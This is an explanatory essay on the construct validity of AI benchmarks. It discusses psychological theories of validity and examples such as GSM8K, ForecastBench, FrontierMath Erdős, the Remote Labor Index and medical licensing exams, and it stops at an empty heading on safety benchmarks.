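# Do AI benchmarks measure the abilities they are named for, and when are their results useful evidence?

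## What does it mean for a benchmark to measure an ability?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be photographs to label, programs to repair or questions from a medical licensing exam. Most recent benchmarks test large language models, which are trained on huge quantities of text to predict the next word and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers publish the scores when they release a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks are also among the tools for deciding whether a model has "high impact capabilities" and so falls under stricter rules.

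In the 1960s, AI researchers promised their main funder, the American defence research agency DARPA, that machines would soon translate languages and recognise objects. The researchers did not deliver, and DARPA had no good way to tell whether anyone was making progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes the agency's solution in the late 1980s, which was to set concrete problems, provide public data to build on, and score entrants on examples they had not seen. MNIST, a benchmark from 1998, follows this pattern. A program has to name the handwritten digit in a small grey image, and hardly anyone would dispute what a high score means.

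Benchmarks for language models are now named after things such as reasoning, morality and theory of mind (the grasp of what other people believe and want). Psychologists call these constructs, meaning abilities or traits that people cannot observe directly and have to infer from behaviour. A benchmark's target ability is the ability it is named for or that its authors say it measures. When the target ability is a construct, a high score does not settle how much of it the model has.

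### The parts of a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks and divides each into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. The phenomenon is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, the task is what the model has to do, the metric is the rule for scoring it, and the claim is what people conclude from the result.

Their worked example is GSM8K, a widely used benchmark from 2021. Its phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems like this one. A baker makes four trays of twelve rolls and sells thirty, so how many rolls remain? Its metric is exact match, so an answer counts only if it is the same as the stored answer, here 18. Its claim, made in the paper that introduced GSM8K, is that the problems are useful for probing the "informal reasoning ability" of language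 models.

Someone chose each of these parts and could have chosen differently. GSM8K's creators attributed the difficulty of its problems to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but the problems also require arithmetic, and the creators gave their own model a calculator for it. Running a model without a calculator makes the test slightly different. Bean and colleagues would have preferred to let the model answer with an expression such as 4 × 12 − 30 and have the scoring program calculate the result. They judge GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school maths questions, but they doubt interpretations that extend "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

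### From a score to a claim

If a model gets 80% of a benchmark's problems right, that score describes only how it did on those problems on that occasion, but people usually infer more from it. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the logic of such inferences as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the additional assumptions, and I for the inference someone wants to draw. More ambitious inferences need more assumptions.

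| Statement | What must hold in addition |
|---|---|
| The model got 80% of these items right | The scoring was correct |
| It would get about 80% of such items right in general | The items are a large, fair sample, and the model did not learn from them |
| It can reason mathematically | The items and metric represent mathematical reasoning, and other sound tests of it give similar results |
| It will be useful for checking a firm's accounts | The work depends on that ability, under similar conditions, and the scoring reflects what mistakes cost |

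Statistics alone can only justify generalizing from a benchmark's items to the population of questions they were drawn from. The observed error of a model f on n items is R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is the stored answer, and ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A score of 80% is an observed error of 0.2. The aim is to estimate the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average over the whole population. If the items are independent draws from that population, the standard error of an 80% score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), or 4 percentage points with 100 items and about 1.3 with 1,000. With 1,000 items, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 77.5% to 82.5%. The calculation fails if the model saw the questions during training, and it doesn't show whether the questions measure mathematical ability.

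Concluding from such items that a program "can reason mathematically" requires saying what mathematical reasoning includes. Besides solving arithmetic word problems, it surely includes other skills, such as writing proofs and noticing that a question has no answer. The metric also has to fit the ability. ImageNet, for years the leading benchmark for labelling photographs, allowed a program five guesses per image and gave full marks if one was right. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a program that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan for a picture of a miniature schnauzer gets full marks, although four of the guesses are absurd. A program that guesses two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets nothing, although these are more sensible guesses for a picture of a dog sitting in a street.

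Inferring usefulness from a benchmark score requires another kind of assumption. An accountant cares whether an error is a penny or a million pounds, but exact-match scoring marks both equally wrong. A firm's records are also longer and messier than a three-sentence problem about rolls.

People tend to go directly from the top of the table to the lower rows. Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities.

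### Evidence that a score means what it should

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. The term was introduced by a committee of the American Psychological Association that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what publishers should investigate before selling a psychological test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account of the idea. Over time, psychologists have distinguished several kinds of evidence for construct validity.

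Face validity is the weakest kind of validity and means only that a test looks as if it measures the ability, as GSM8K looks like a maths test. Content validity requires the tasks to cover all the important aspects of the ability. Ecological validity concerns how closely the test resembles the settings in which people will use the ability. To assess criterion validity, a researcher compares scores with an outcome outside the test, called the criterion. If the criterion comes later, as when an employer compares entrance test scores with performance at work over the next year, the comparison provides evidence about predictive validity.

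Convergent validity means that a test's scores agree with scores on other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity means that they agree less well with scores on tests of different abilities. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an imaginary test, X, which correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.) X might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. If X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims, then ambition becomes an unlikely explanation.

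The same reasoning applies to language models. Kearns argues that if two benchmarks both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. If their scores correlate no more strongly with each other than with scores on geography or history trivia, there is little reason to speak of a distinct mathematical ability rather than a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

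The way test-takers reach their answers is also evidence of what a test measures. If pupils fail a maths test mostly because they misread the questions, a low score is weaker evidence that they are bad at maths. Bean and colleagues similarly recommend analysing the errors models make on benchmarks, but GSM8K's creators did not carry out such an analysis.

A test can fall short as a measure of an ability in two basic ways. The first is underrepresentation, which means that the test leaves out important parts of the ability. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that borrows its questions from an exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so the scores don't predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models. The second is irrelevant variance, which means that scores differ because of something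 other than the ability. It can lower scores, as when a model gives the right answer in the wrong format, or raise them, as when the material happens to be familiar. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick expected every test to have both problems to some degree.

What counts as irrelevant depends on how one defines the ability. Messick notes that skill in explaining mathematics might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of "mathematical power", a broader notion that American maths teachers had adopted. Similarly, reading comprehension is part of the ability when GSM8K scores are used to support a claim about solving word problems, but irrelevant when the claim is about pure logical reasoning.

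We can sometimes estimate roughly how much of the variation in a test's scores reflects the ability it is named for. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity that correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the dependable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, that suggests creativity accounts for at least 0.60², or 36%. Its share would then lie between 36% and 84%, which is a wide range but more informative than a verdict of "valid" or "invalid".

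### Reliability is not validity

Reliability is how consistently repeated measurement gives the same result, whether or not it measures the right thing. Suppose a model can solve 80 of the 100 problems in a benchmark with exact-match scoring. In 20 of those 80 it adds a unit to the answer, such as "18 rolls" where the stored answer is "18", and the scoring program marks it wrong. Five runs give scores of 60%, 61%, 60%, 59% and 60%. A teacher then tests the same model by hand, with ten fresh problems each time, and gets 70%, 90%, 80%, 100% and 60%. The teacher's scores are less reliable than the benchmark's, but their average of 80% matches the share of benchmark problems the model can solve.

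The benchmark is highly reliable, but its score is about twenty points off. The teacher's results average 80, which is correct, but they scatter widely because each session has only ten problems (the standard error is about 13 points). Adding problems would make both measurements steadier, but it would not correct the benchmark's twenty-point error.

Test designers often assess reliability by checking that the items in a test agree with one another, but Cronbach and Meehl warn that high agreement of this kind may lower validity. A hundred nearly identical problems about rolls would agree closely but cover very little of mathematics. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers do the work Cronbach and Meehl called for, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Schimmack adds that without valid measures, we learn nothing even from replicable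 results.

### Three accounts of validity

A disagreement about the nature of validity underlies these methods. The debate about AI has drawn on three accounts from psychology, which give different meanings to the claim "this benchmark measures reasoning."

Cronbach and Meehl hold that saying what a construct is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They call the system of laws a nomological network. Some of its laws connect constructs with one another, and some must connect constructs with things people can observe. They use temperature as an example. People first judged temperature by touch, then noticed that a column of mercury rose and fell with what they felt. The mercury behaved more regularly than the skin, giving much the same melting point for a substance each time, and physicists eventually explained why with a theory of molecules. By then touch, the original criterion, had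 become unimportant. People can thus come to trust a test over the standard they first checked it against, but they have to accept the same network. If one psychologist counts suppressed hostility as aggression and another counts only assault, the second may conclude that a test fails from the same evidence that satisfies the first.

On this account, a benchmark measures reasoning in language models if its scores relate to other measurements in the expected way. Across many models, its scores should correlate with scores on syllogisms, number sequences and planning problems, and more weakly with scores on tests of neighbouring abilities. Checking this requires results from more than one benchmark.

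Messick argued in 1989 that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it, rather than to the test itself, and that the consequences of those actions are part of the evidence. Michael Kane later developed this into the view that validation is an argument. Freiesleben and Zezulka follow Kane's version in four steps: state the intended inference, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against them, and limit the inference to what the evidence supports. Calling a language model benchmark such as GSM8K valid is therefore incomplete without specifying what the score is for. Its validity may differ between choosing a homework helper and certifying an accountant.

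Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought the subject had become needlessly complicated. On their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. If nothing in reality corresponds to "intelligence", it is hard to see how a test could measure it, however well its scores correlate with other things. This is a strict standard for language model benchmarks. For a benchmark to measure mathematical reasoning, something in the model has to be mathematical reasoning, and models with more of it have to score higher because of it. If the scores differ only because some models have memorised more solutions, the benchmark does not measure reasoning.

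Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, sides with Cronbach and Meehl. He objects to the causal account because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in the ways we associate with reasoning. He places the burden of proof on those who think it does possess one. He objects to Messick and Kane because they focus on what people may infer from a score and offer little help in saying what the score measures. He thinks researchers need that help more than anything else when the meaning of a term like "reasoning" is in dispute. He adds that psychologists' nomological networks have stayed sparse because it is hard to get the same people to take dozens of different tests, whereas it is easy to run dozens of benchmarks on the same model.

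Freiesleben proposes that researchers start with an existing network before writing any test questions. One example is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which groups narrow tasks under broad capabilities such as reasoning, and groups those capabilities under a general factor. The researchers then build and check a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, and combine the results into a weighted reasoning score. Finally, they check whether the scores relate to other measures as the theory predicts. Reasoning scores, for example, should rise with working memory scores and be unrelated to emotional intelligence scores. If the results disagree with the theory, the benchmarks or the network may be at fault, and we can't tell from the data which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, but he accepts that a theory of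 human minds may need revision before it fits language models.

A defender of the causal account can point to interpretability research, which looks for the internal parts of a model that produce particular behaviour. Researchers have found such mechanisms for addition and for facts about particular places, but in Freiesleben's view they have not yet found one that matches a capability as broad as reasoning. A better reply is Borsboom's older one, that correlations are not enough, however strong. Freiesleben answers that real causes would produce correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition. That is fair, but there is a particular reason to want more than correlations for language models, because their size strongly influences performance on most tasks, as Kearns stresses. Two benchmarks may therefore agree across a collection of models simply because bigger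 models do better on both, and this convergent evidence would look good even if neither benchmark measured reasoning. The discriminant part of Freiesleben's procedure offers some protection, since size would also produce correlations where the theory predicts none.

Followers of Messick and Kane can reply more easily, by adding the network to their own account. Kane thought that inferences about theoretical constructs typically require one, and Freiesleben mentions with some sympathy the suggestion that the accounts complement each other. An argument for "this model can reason" would then list a network among its assumptions, while an argument for "this model can fill in tax forms" could rest on a trial with tax forms instead. This seems the most workable of the three positions for someone who has to act on a score. Freiesleben himself took an argument-based approach in his earlier paper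 with Zezulka, though for narrower tasks than reasoning.

### One score, several claims

Whichever account one prefers, the same score can be good evidence for a narrow claim and poor evidence for a broad one. In ImageNet's yearly challenge, for example, the best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. These error rates did not hold even for new photographs chosen to resemble the originals. When other researchers rebuilt the test set, copying the original method of collection as closely as they could, the programs they tried did about 11–14% worse. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the scores do support the narrower claim that the methods which improved results on ImageNet also improved image classification.

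WeatherBench, another of their examples, is a better-made test, but the same limit applies at a later step. By default it compares weather forecasting models on global records from the most recent year, using targets and metrics that meteorologists endorse. GraphCast was the first machine-learning model to beat the leading conventional forecasting system on several key measures. But an energy company estimating its solar and wind power also needs to know how uncertain a forecast is, which GraphCast does not report, and it often needs finer detail than WeatherBench tests. GraphCast also tends to hedge at longer range by producing blurred forecasts, and the standard metrics often penalise misses on storms too lightly. Its results are good evidence that it predicts the weather accurately by the usual measures, but much weaker evidence that the company should switch to it.

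## When does a benchmark test the ability directly, and when does it test a stand-in?

A benchmark tests an ability directly if its tasks, conditions and scoring are those of the ability itself. Otherwise it is a proxy, a measurable stand-in that people expect to rise and fall with the ability. The same benchmark can be both. WeatherBench, for example, tests forecast accuracy almost directly but is only a proxy for usefulness to an energy company. Anyone who relies on a proxy needs extra evidence that it and the ability rise and fall together in the systems being tested.

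A benchmark can test an ability more or less directly, depending on its task, conditions, grading, and choice of items. Suppose a law firm wants to know how well a model translates contracts. The most direct benchmark would have the model translate whole contracts rather than, say, pick the best of four versions of a sentence. The model would work under the same conditions as a translator, who has dictionaries, the firm's older contracts, a deadline, and a client who can explain what a clause means. Each translation would be graded by whether a lawyer would let the client sign it, rather than by an easier standard such as how many words it shares with a stored translation. The contracts would be a fair sample of those the firm receives, not just those available online.

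A benchmark can be direct in one of these respects and not in another. SWE-bench gives models bug reports from real software projects, but it accepts any repair that passes a set of automated tests, which is not how the projects' maintainers decide what to accept. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed use complete real-world tasks.

The table gives rough ratings for five tests. Among them are ForecastBench, in which models estimate the chances of future events; FrontierMath Erdős, a set of unsolved mathematical problems; and the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects.

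| Test, and the ability people want to infer | Real task? | Real conditions? | Real standard? | Fair sample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go match: playing Go | Yes | Yes, with tournament clocks | Yes, the rules decide | Depends on the opponents |
| ForecastBench: forecasting | Partly, yes/no questions only | Partly, no revising | Yes, events decide | Partly, many questions come from data series |
| FrontierMath Erdős: solving open problems | Yes, plus a formal proof | Partly, fixed budget and no internet | Yes for correctness | No, one mathematician's selection |
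| Remote Labor Index: remote freelance work | Yes | Partly, no client to ask | Mostly, judges stand in for the client | Partly, 23 of 64 categories |
| Medical licensing exam: practising medicine | No | No | No, an answer key | Partly, knowledge but not patients |

### Games and forecasts

In a game such as Go, the rules define winning, and playing well means beating good opponents. The four-to-one win by DeepMind's program AlphaGo over the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 was therefore direct evidence of how well it played Go. The sample of opponents still matters, because a program that beats one champion may have a weakness that another player would find. The test is also direct only for Go. People long treated chess as a stand-in for general intelligence, but programs that could do nothing except play chess came to beat the best human players.

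Forecasting can be tested almost as directly, because predictions can be checked against what happens. For ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute collects probabilities for future events and scores them once the outcomes are known. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that this removes the risk that the answers were in a model's training data.

Half of the overall score comes from dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and public data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half comes from market questions, which the institute takes from four forecasting platforms. These more often concern one-off events. The basic measure is the Brier score, (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)², where pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.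 Someone who gives an event 80% scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

The human comparison group is superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In an earlier update, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better), and the institute projected that models would catch up in late 2026. They probably did so a little early, according to the July 2026 results in the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. The difference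 in accuracy between it and the superforecasters could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were 0.14 to 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

These p-values do not prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally good. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the AI systems have since answered different questions. The institute adjusts for question difficulty, but it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions quickly and without their usual teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but both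 points are about how the test was run and seem fair. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster also worries that with several AI systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually beat the superforecasters' score by luck.

The market questions have a more basic problem. Forecasters can see the current market price, which is already a good estimate of the answer. The institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. A model that copies the price gets a decent score without doing any forecasting. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared forecasters with the prices they had received. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August, and of those with enough settled market questions to check, 442 did worse than the price. None clearly did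 better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Matching a good market is not a poor result, but we can't tell from the score alone how much forecasting the forecaster did.

ForecastBench also covers only part of a forecaster's work. All its questions have yes-or-no answers, and it doesn't score how well forecasters revise their forecasts as news arrives. It also doesn't test the ability to choose and write good questions. When Good Judgment tried using models to write questions, the models produced ones that relied on nonexistent data or left unclear what would count as a yes.

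### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved mathematical problems share the main advantage of forecasting questions. If nobody knows the answer, no model can have memorised it.

Proofs are hard to grade. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that correctness was hard to establish without expert reviewers. Lean, a programming language for proofs, removes most of this difficulty. A mathematician or a model writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, and a computer checks every step. People then only need to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem.

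On these terms the AI results of 2026 are very strong evidence. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by one unreleased model. One manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the full Riemann hypothesis, which is that all the function's nontrivial zeros lie on a single line.

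djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reports that dozens of open problems fell within a few months, either to AI systems or to people with heavy AI assistance, and writes that the event has no precedent in the history of science. One might suspect that AI systems are mainly good at searching for counterexamples. But Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 21%, were counterexamples.

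It is hard to imagine more direct evidence that AI can solve problems mathematicians care about than the conjectures it has already solved. But calculating a success rate also requires the number of failures, which companies have seldom published. In August 2026, a commenter on Understanding AI could only guess that OpenAI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it had tried.

The October release was better in this respect because OpenAI disclosed that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, which makes 372 a success rate of about 9%. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the 372 were full solutions, while most of the others settled special cases. If only full solutions count, the rate is about 6%. OpenAI had given a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement, and a reader who saw only the list of successes could not have told these rates apart. Leech and colleagues also note that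 only ten of the results came with the prompts OpenAI had used. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service, but that average leaves out the computing used on failed attempts.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark that fixes the list of problems and the budget in advance. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, of which 652 were unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose 68 that he considered significant and difficult. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and an offline library of papers, and had to produce a proof or disproof that the proof checker Lean accepted. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

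Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets than the benchmark's rules allow. Astra solved three more, one in two of four attempts and the others in one of three. These attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. So the benchmark score of 3% describes what Astra did in one attempt on a fixed budget, and 7% is closer to what it could do with more attempts and a larger budget. Both figures date from September, before the autumn results.

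Requiring a Lean proof also adds a second task, formalizing the solution. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked an advanced result that the paper could cite. A model could therefore solve a problem but run out of money before it finished the formal proof.

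Epoch AI's other collection of unsolved problems uses small programs instead of Lean to check answers. *About FrontierMath* explains that a model has to find a specific object, such as a whole-number solution to an equation. This requirement excludes every question whose answer is a general proof, and it tilts the collection towards combinatorics and number theory. Epoch AI guesses that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution. By August 2026, AI systems had solved three of the 50, which would be 7% to 10% of the solvable ones.

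However researchers check the answers, a person has already chosen the question. In *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* (2025), Epoch AI acknowledged that it could not measure whether a model makes interesting conjectures, generalises known results or carries a technique from one field into another. Mathematical work also includes explaining results. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) quotes the independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on its release and called it "the beginning, not the completion, of the process of human understanding". Erdős was famous partly for the problems he posed, and a score for solving them doesn't measure the ability to pose them.

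### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index applies the same idea to ordinary jobs. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. Each of the 240 projects consists of a written brief, the files needed to carry it out, and the work the professional produced. The projects include product designs, architectural drawings, video games, data analysis and audio editing. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few took more than 100 hours or cost over $10,000. All but ten are private, to keep them out of training data.

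An AI agent, a model that works through many steps with software tools, receives the brief and the files and returns finished work. Three human judges compare this work with the professional's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

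In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, while GPT-5 scored 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.8%. The judges found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing or incomplete parts in 36%, and corrupted or empty files in 18%. One typical failure was an eight-second video when the brief called for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly things like sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

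In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed a score of 41.3% for that model at its high effort setting. The next best model in the same table scored 21.3%. With 240 projects, the standard error of a 41.3% score is about 3 percentage points, so luck in the choice of projects could not explain the gap between the two models or the even larger rise from 2.5% thirteen months earlier.

The index tests fairly directly whether an agent can complete a self-contained digital project from a full brief, but freelancers do more than that. Each brief comes from the professional who had already done the job, and the researchers checked that it was complete, whereas real clients often leave things out or change their minds. The index excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. It also leaves out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's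 position in search results, and work that is hard to judge in a web browser, such as back-end programming. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues accept that even an agent that scored 100% might do worse than people on the work they left out.

The judges are also a stand-in for the clients who paid. They took 11.4 minutes on average to assess each piece of work. They agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but almost all the work failed, and two judges who each rejected 97% of it at random would also agree about 94% of the time. When the judges compared two agents' work, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, and rarely chose opposite winners, which is better evidence that they could tell good work from bad. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on the main score to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex. A small error in a convincing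 architectural drawing is harder to notice than an empty file, so the scores of late 2026 may contain more mistakes by the judges than the first ones did.

The automation rate counts a $50 logo and a $10,000 design project equally, so it does not measure a share of the freelance economy. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, but these were worth $1,720 out of $143,991, or 1.2%. A score of 41.3% does not mean that an agent could take over 41% of freelancers' income, and someone would still have to find out which of its projects had failed.

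### Exams written for people

A medical licensing exam directly tests the ability to answer exam questions, but it is only a stand-in for a test of medical practice. The exam gives a tidy description of a case and usually a list of possible answers, while a doctor has to get the facts from a patient who may forget or hide some of them, and then deal with the consequences of being wrong. The bar exam is a similar stand-in for legal practice.

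This proxy works reasonably well for people, mostly for reasons outside the exam itself. Medical candidates have spent years in lectures and on hospital wards, and that training improves both their exam results and their work with patients. People also find it hard to memorize the answers to thousands of possible questions, so candidates who do well usually understand a good deal of medicine. And examiners can leave out abilities that nearly every adult has, such as noticing that a patient is frightened or remembering what the patient said five minutes ago.

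Suppose that 90% of the medical graduates who score above 80% on an exam turn out to be safe with patients. That figure describes people who went through medical school. A language model may reach the same score by learning from textbooks, journals and old exam papers, with a better memory for text than any candidate and no experience on a ward. The graduates' safety record therefore gives us no reason to put the model's chance of being safe at 90%.

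The Remote Labor Index gives some evidence that a model can have one skill but lack another that usually accompanies it in people. The agents of 2025 ran on models that did well on difficult knowledge tests, yet some delivered corrupt files or a video one-sixtieth of the required length, errors that any person who could pass those tests would have noticed.

Exams also leave out questions that would be pointless to ask people but useful for testing models. An examiner has no reason to repeat a question in different words, but Bean and colleagues point out that small changes of wording can alter a model's answers. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues recommend testing models where people are reliable and models often are not, for instance by lengthening the numbers in a maths problem or changing details that don't affect the answer.

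Exam scores are still some evidence of a model's practical skill. Doctors need most of what a medical exam covers, so a model that gets drug doses wrong in the exam will probably get them wrong elsewhere. A failure is therefore more informative than a pass, unless the model failed because of the answer format. Exam skill and practical skill may also go together in models because the training that improves one may improve the other. Researchers can check this by giving a range of models both the exam and a set of realistic cases, and seeing whether the models that do better on the exam also do better on the cases.

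## How well do benchmarks fit their names?

Bean and colleagues tried to answer this question for language model benchmarks as a whole. They collected 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to screen out off-topic papers, which left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then rejected 77 of these and answered 21 questions about each of the remaining 445.

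| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| A contested definition | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Items chosen partly because they were easy to get | 27.0% |
| Items chosen only because they were easy to get | 12.3% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
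| Evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |

Only about 41% of the benchmarks come with a widely agreed definition (78.2% × 52.2%). A benchmark can still be good if its definition is contested. Researchers disagree about what "harmlessness" means, for example, but a paper that states which meaning it uses at least gives readers something to judge the score by. Problems arise when someone quotes the score with another meaning in mind.

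The lack of statistical tests is harder to excuse, because they take little work. On a benchmark with 100 items, a three-point lead can easily be due to chance, and five papers in six give no estimate of how likely that is. The 53.4% for evidence of validity is also less reassuring than it looks, because the reviewers counted papers whose authors merely argued that their design captured users' intentions better. Comparisons that could have exposed a bad benchmark were rarer, with 35.2% of papers comparing their benchmark with others of similar abilities and 31.2% comparing it with a more realistic setting.

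These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. Reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice, with moderate agreement (an average kappa of 0.524). Kappa measures agreement, corrected for chance. Here κ = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), where p is the share of answers that matched and k is the number of possible answers. A kappa of 0.524 means that the two codings matched about 76% of the time for a yes-or-no question and about 64% for a question with four options. Deciding whether a definition is "contested" takes more judgement than checking whether a paper reports a statistical test, so the 47.8% is probably less reliable than the 16.0%.

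The review also covers what papers report, not whether their scores are valid. A benchmark may track its target ability closely even if its paper never mentions validity, and a thoughtful discussion doesn't make a bad test valid. The review includes only conference papers up to 2024, so it mostly misses benchmarks that companies publish themselves, and it predates the Remote Labor Index and FrontierMath Erdős. It is good evidence that researchers had neglected validity up to 2024, but weaker evidence about the newest benchmarks.

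### Can any benchmark measure a general ability?

Nearly a fifth of the benchmarks in the review are meant to measure reasoning, an ability with no obvious boundary. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no benchmark can measure an ability that broad. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world, but has a last door, labelled "Everything Else", that leads outside. They compare a benchmark of "language understanding" to this museum because it is a finite collection that particular people chose, but its name implies that it covers everything.

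The creators of GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, gathered 30 proposals for tasks through an informal survey of colleagues, then filtered them largely on practical grounds, such as licensing and whether models still had room to improve. The remaining tasks were all in English and required a judgement about a sentence or a pair of sentences. ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs, also had narrow coverage. In its 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Companies nevertheless drew very broad conclusions from such scores. When a Microsoft model passed the human score on GLUE's successor in 2021, Microsoft called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

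A finite test can still be informative if its items are a fair sample of what it is meant to measure. A poll of a thousand voters can be quite informative about millions of them, because pollsters can draw a random sample from a list of voters. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that involve understanding language, so nobody can draw a fair sample of them, and a larger GLUE would have had the same defect. Raji and colleagues, who compare such benchmarks to a museum, seem to agree, since they write that the solution is not to add more rooms.

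Understood this way, the argument counts against claims of general ability but not against narrower claims. A law firm can still test a model on a random sample of its own contracts, and Raji and colleagues themselves recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks. Benchmarks can also still show that a model lacks a general ability. For example, a model that can't handle negation lacks general language understanding, however well it does on other tasks. Success on many varied tasks also seems to be at least some evidence of a general ability. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely performance on different tasks is correlated, which can't be inferred from a benchmark's name.

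### Safety benchmarks that track capability

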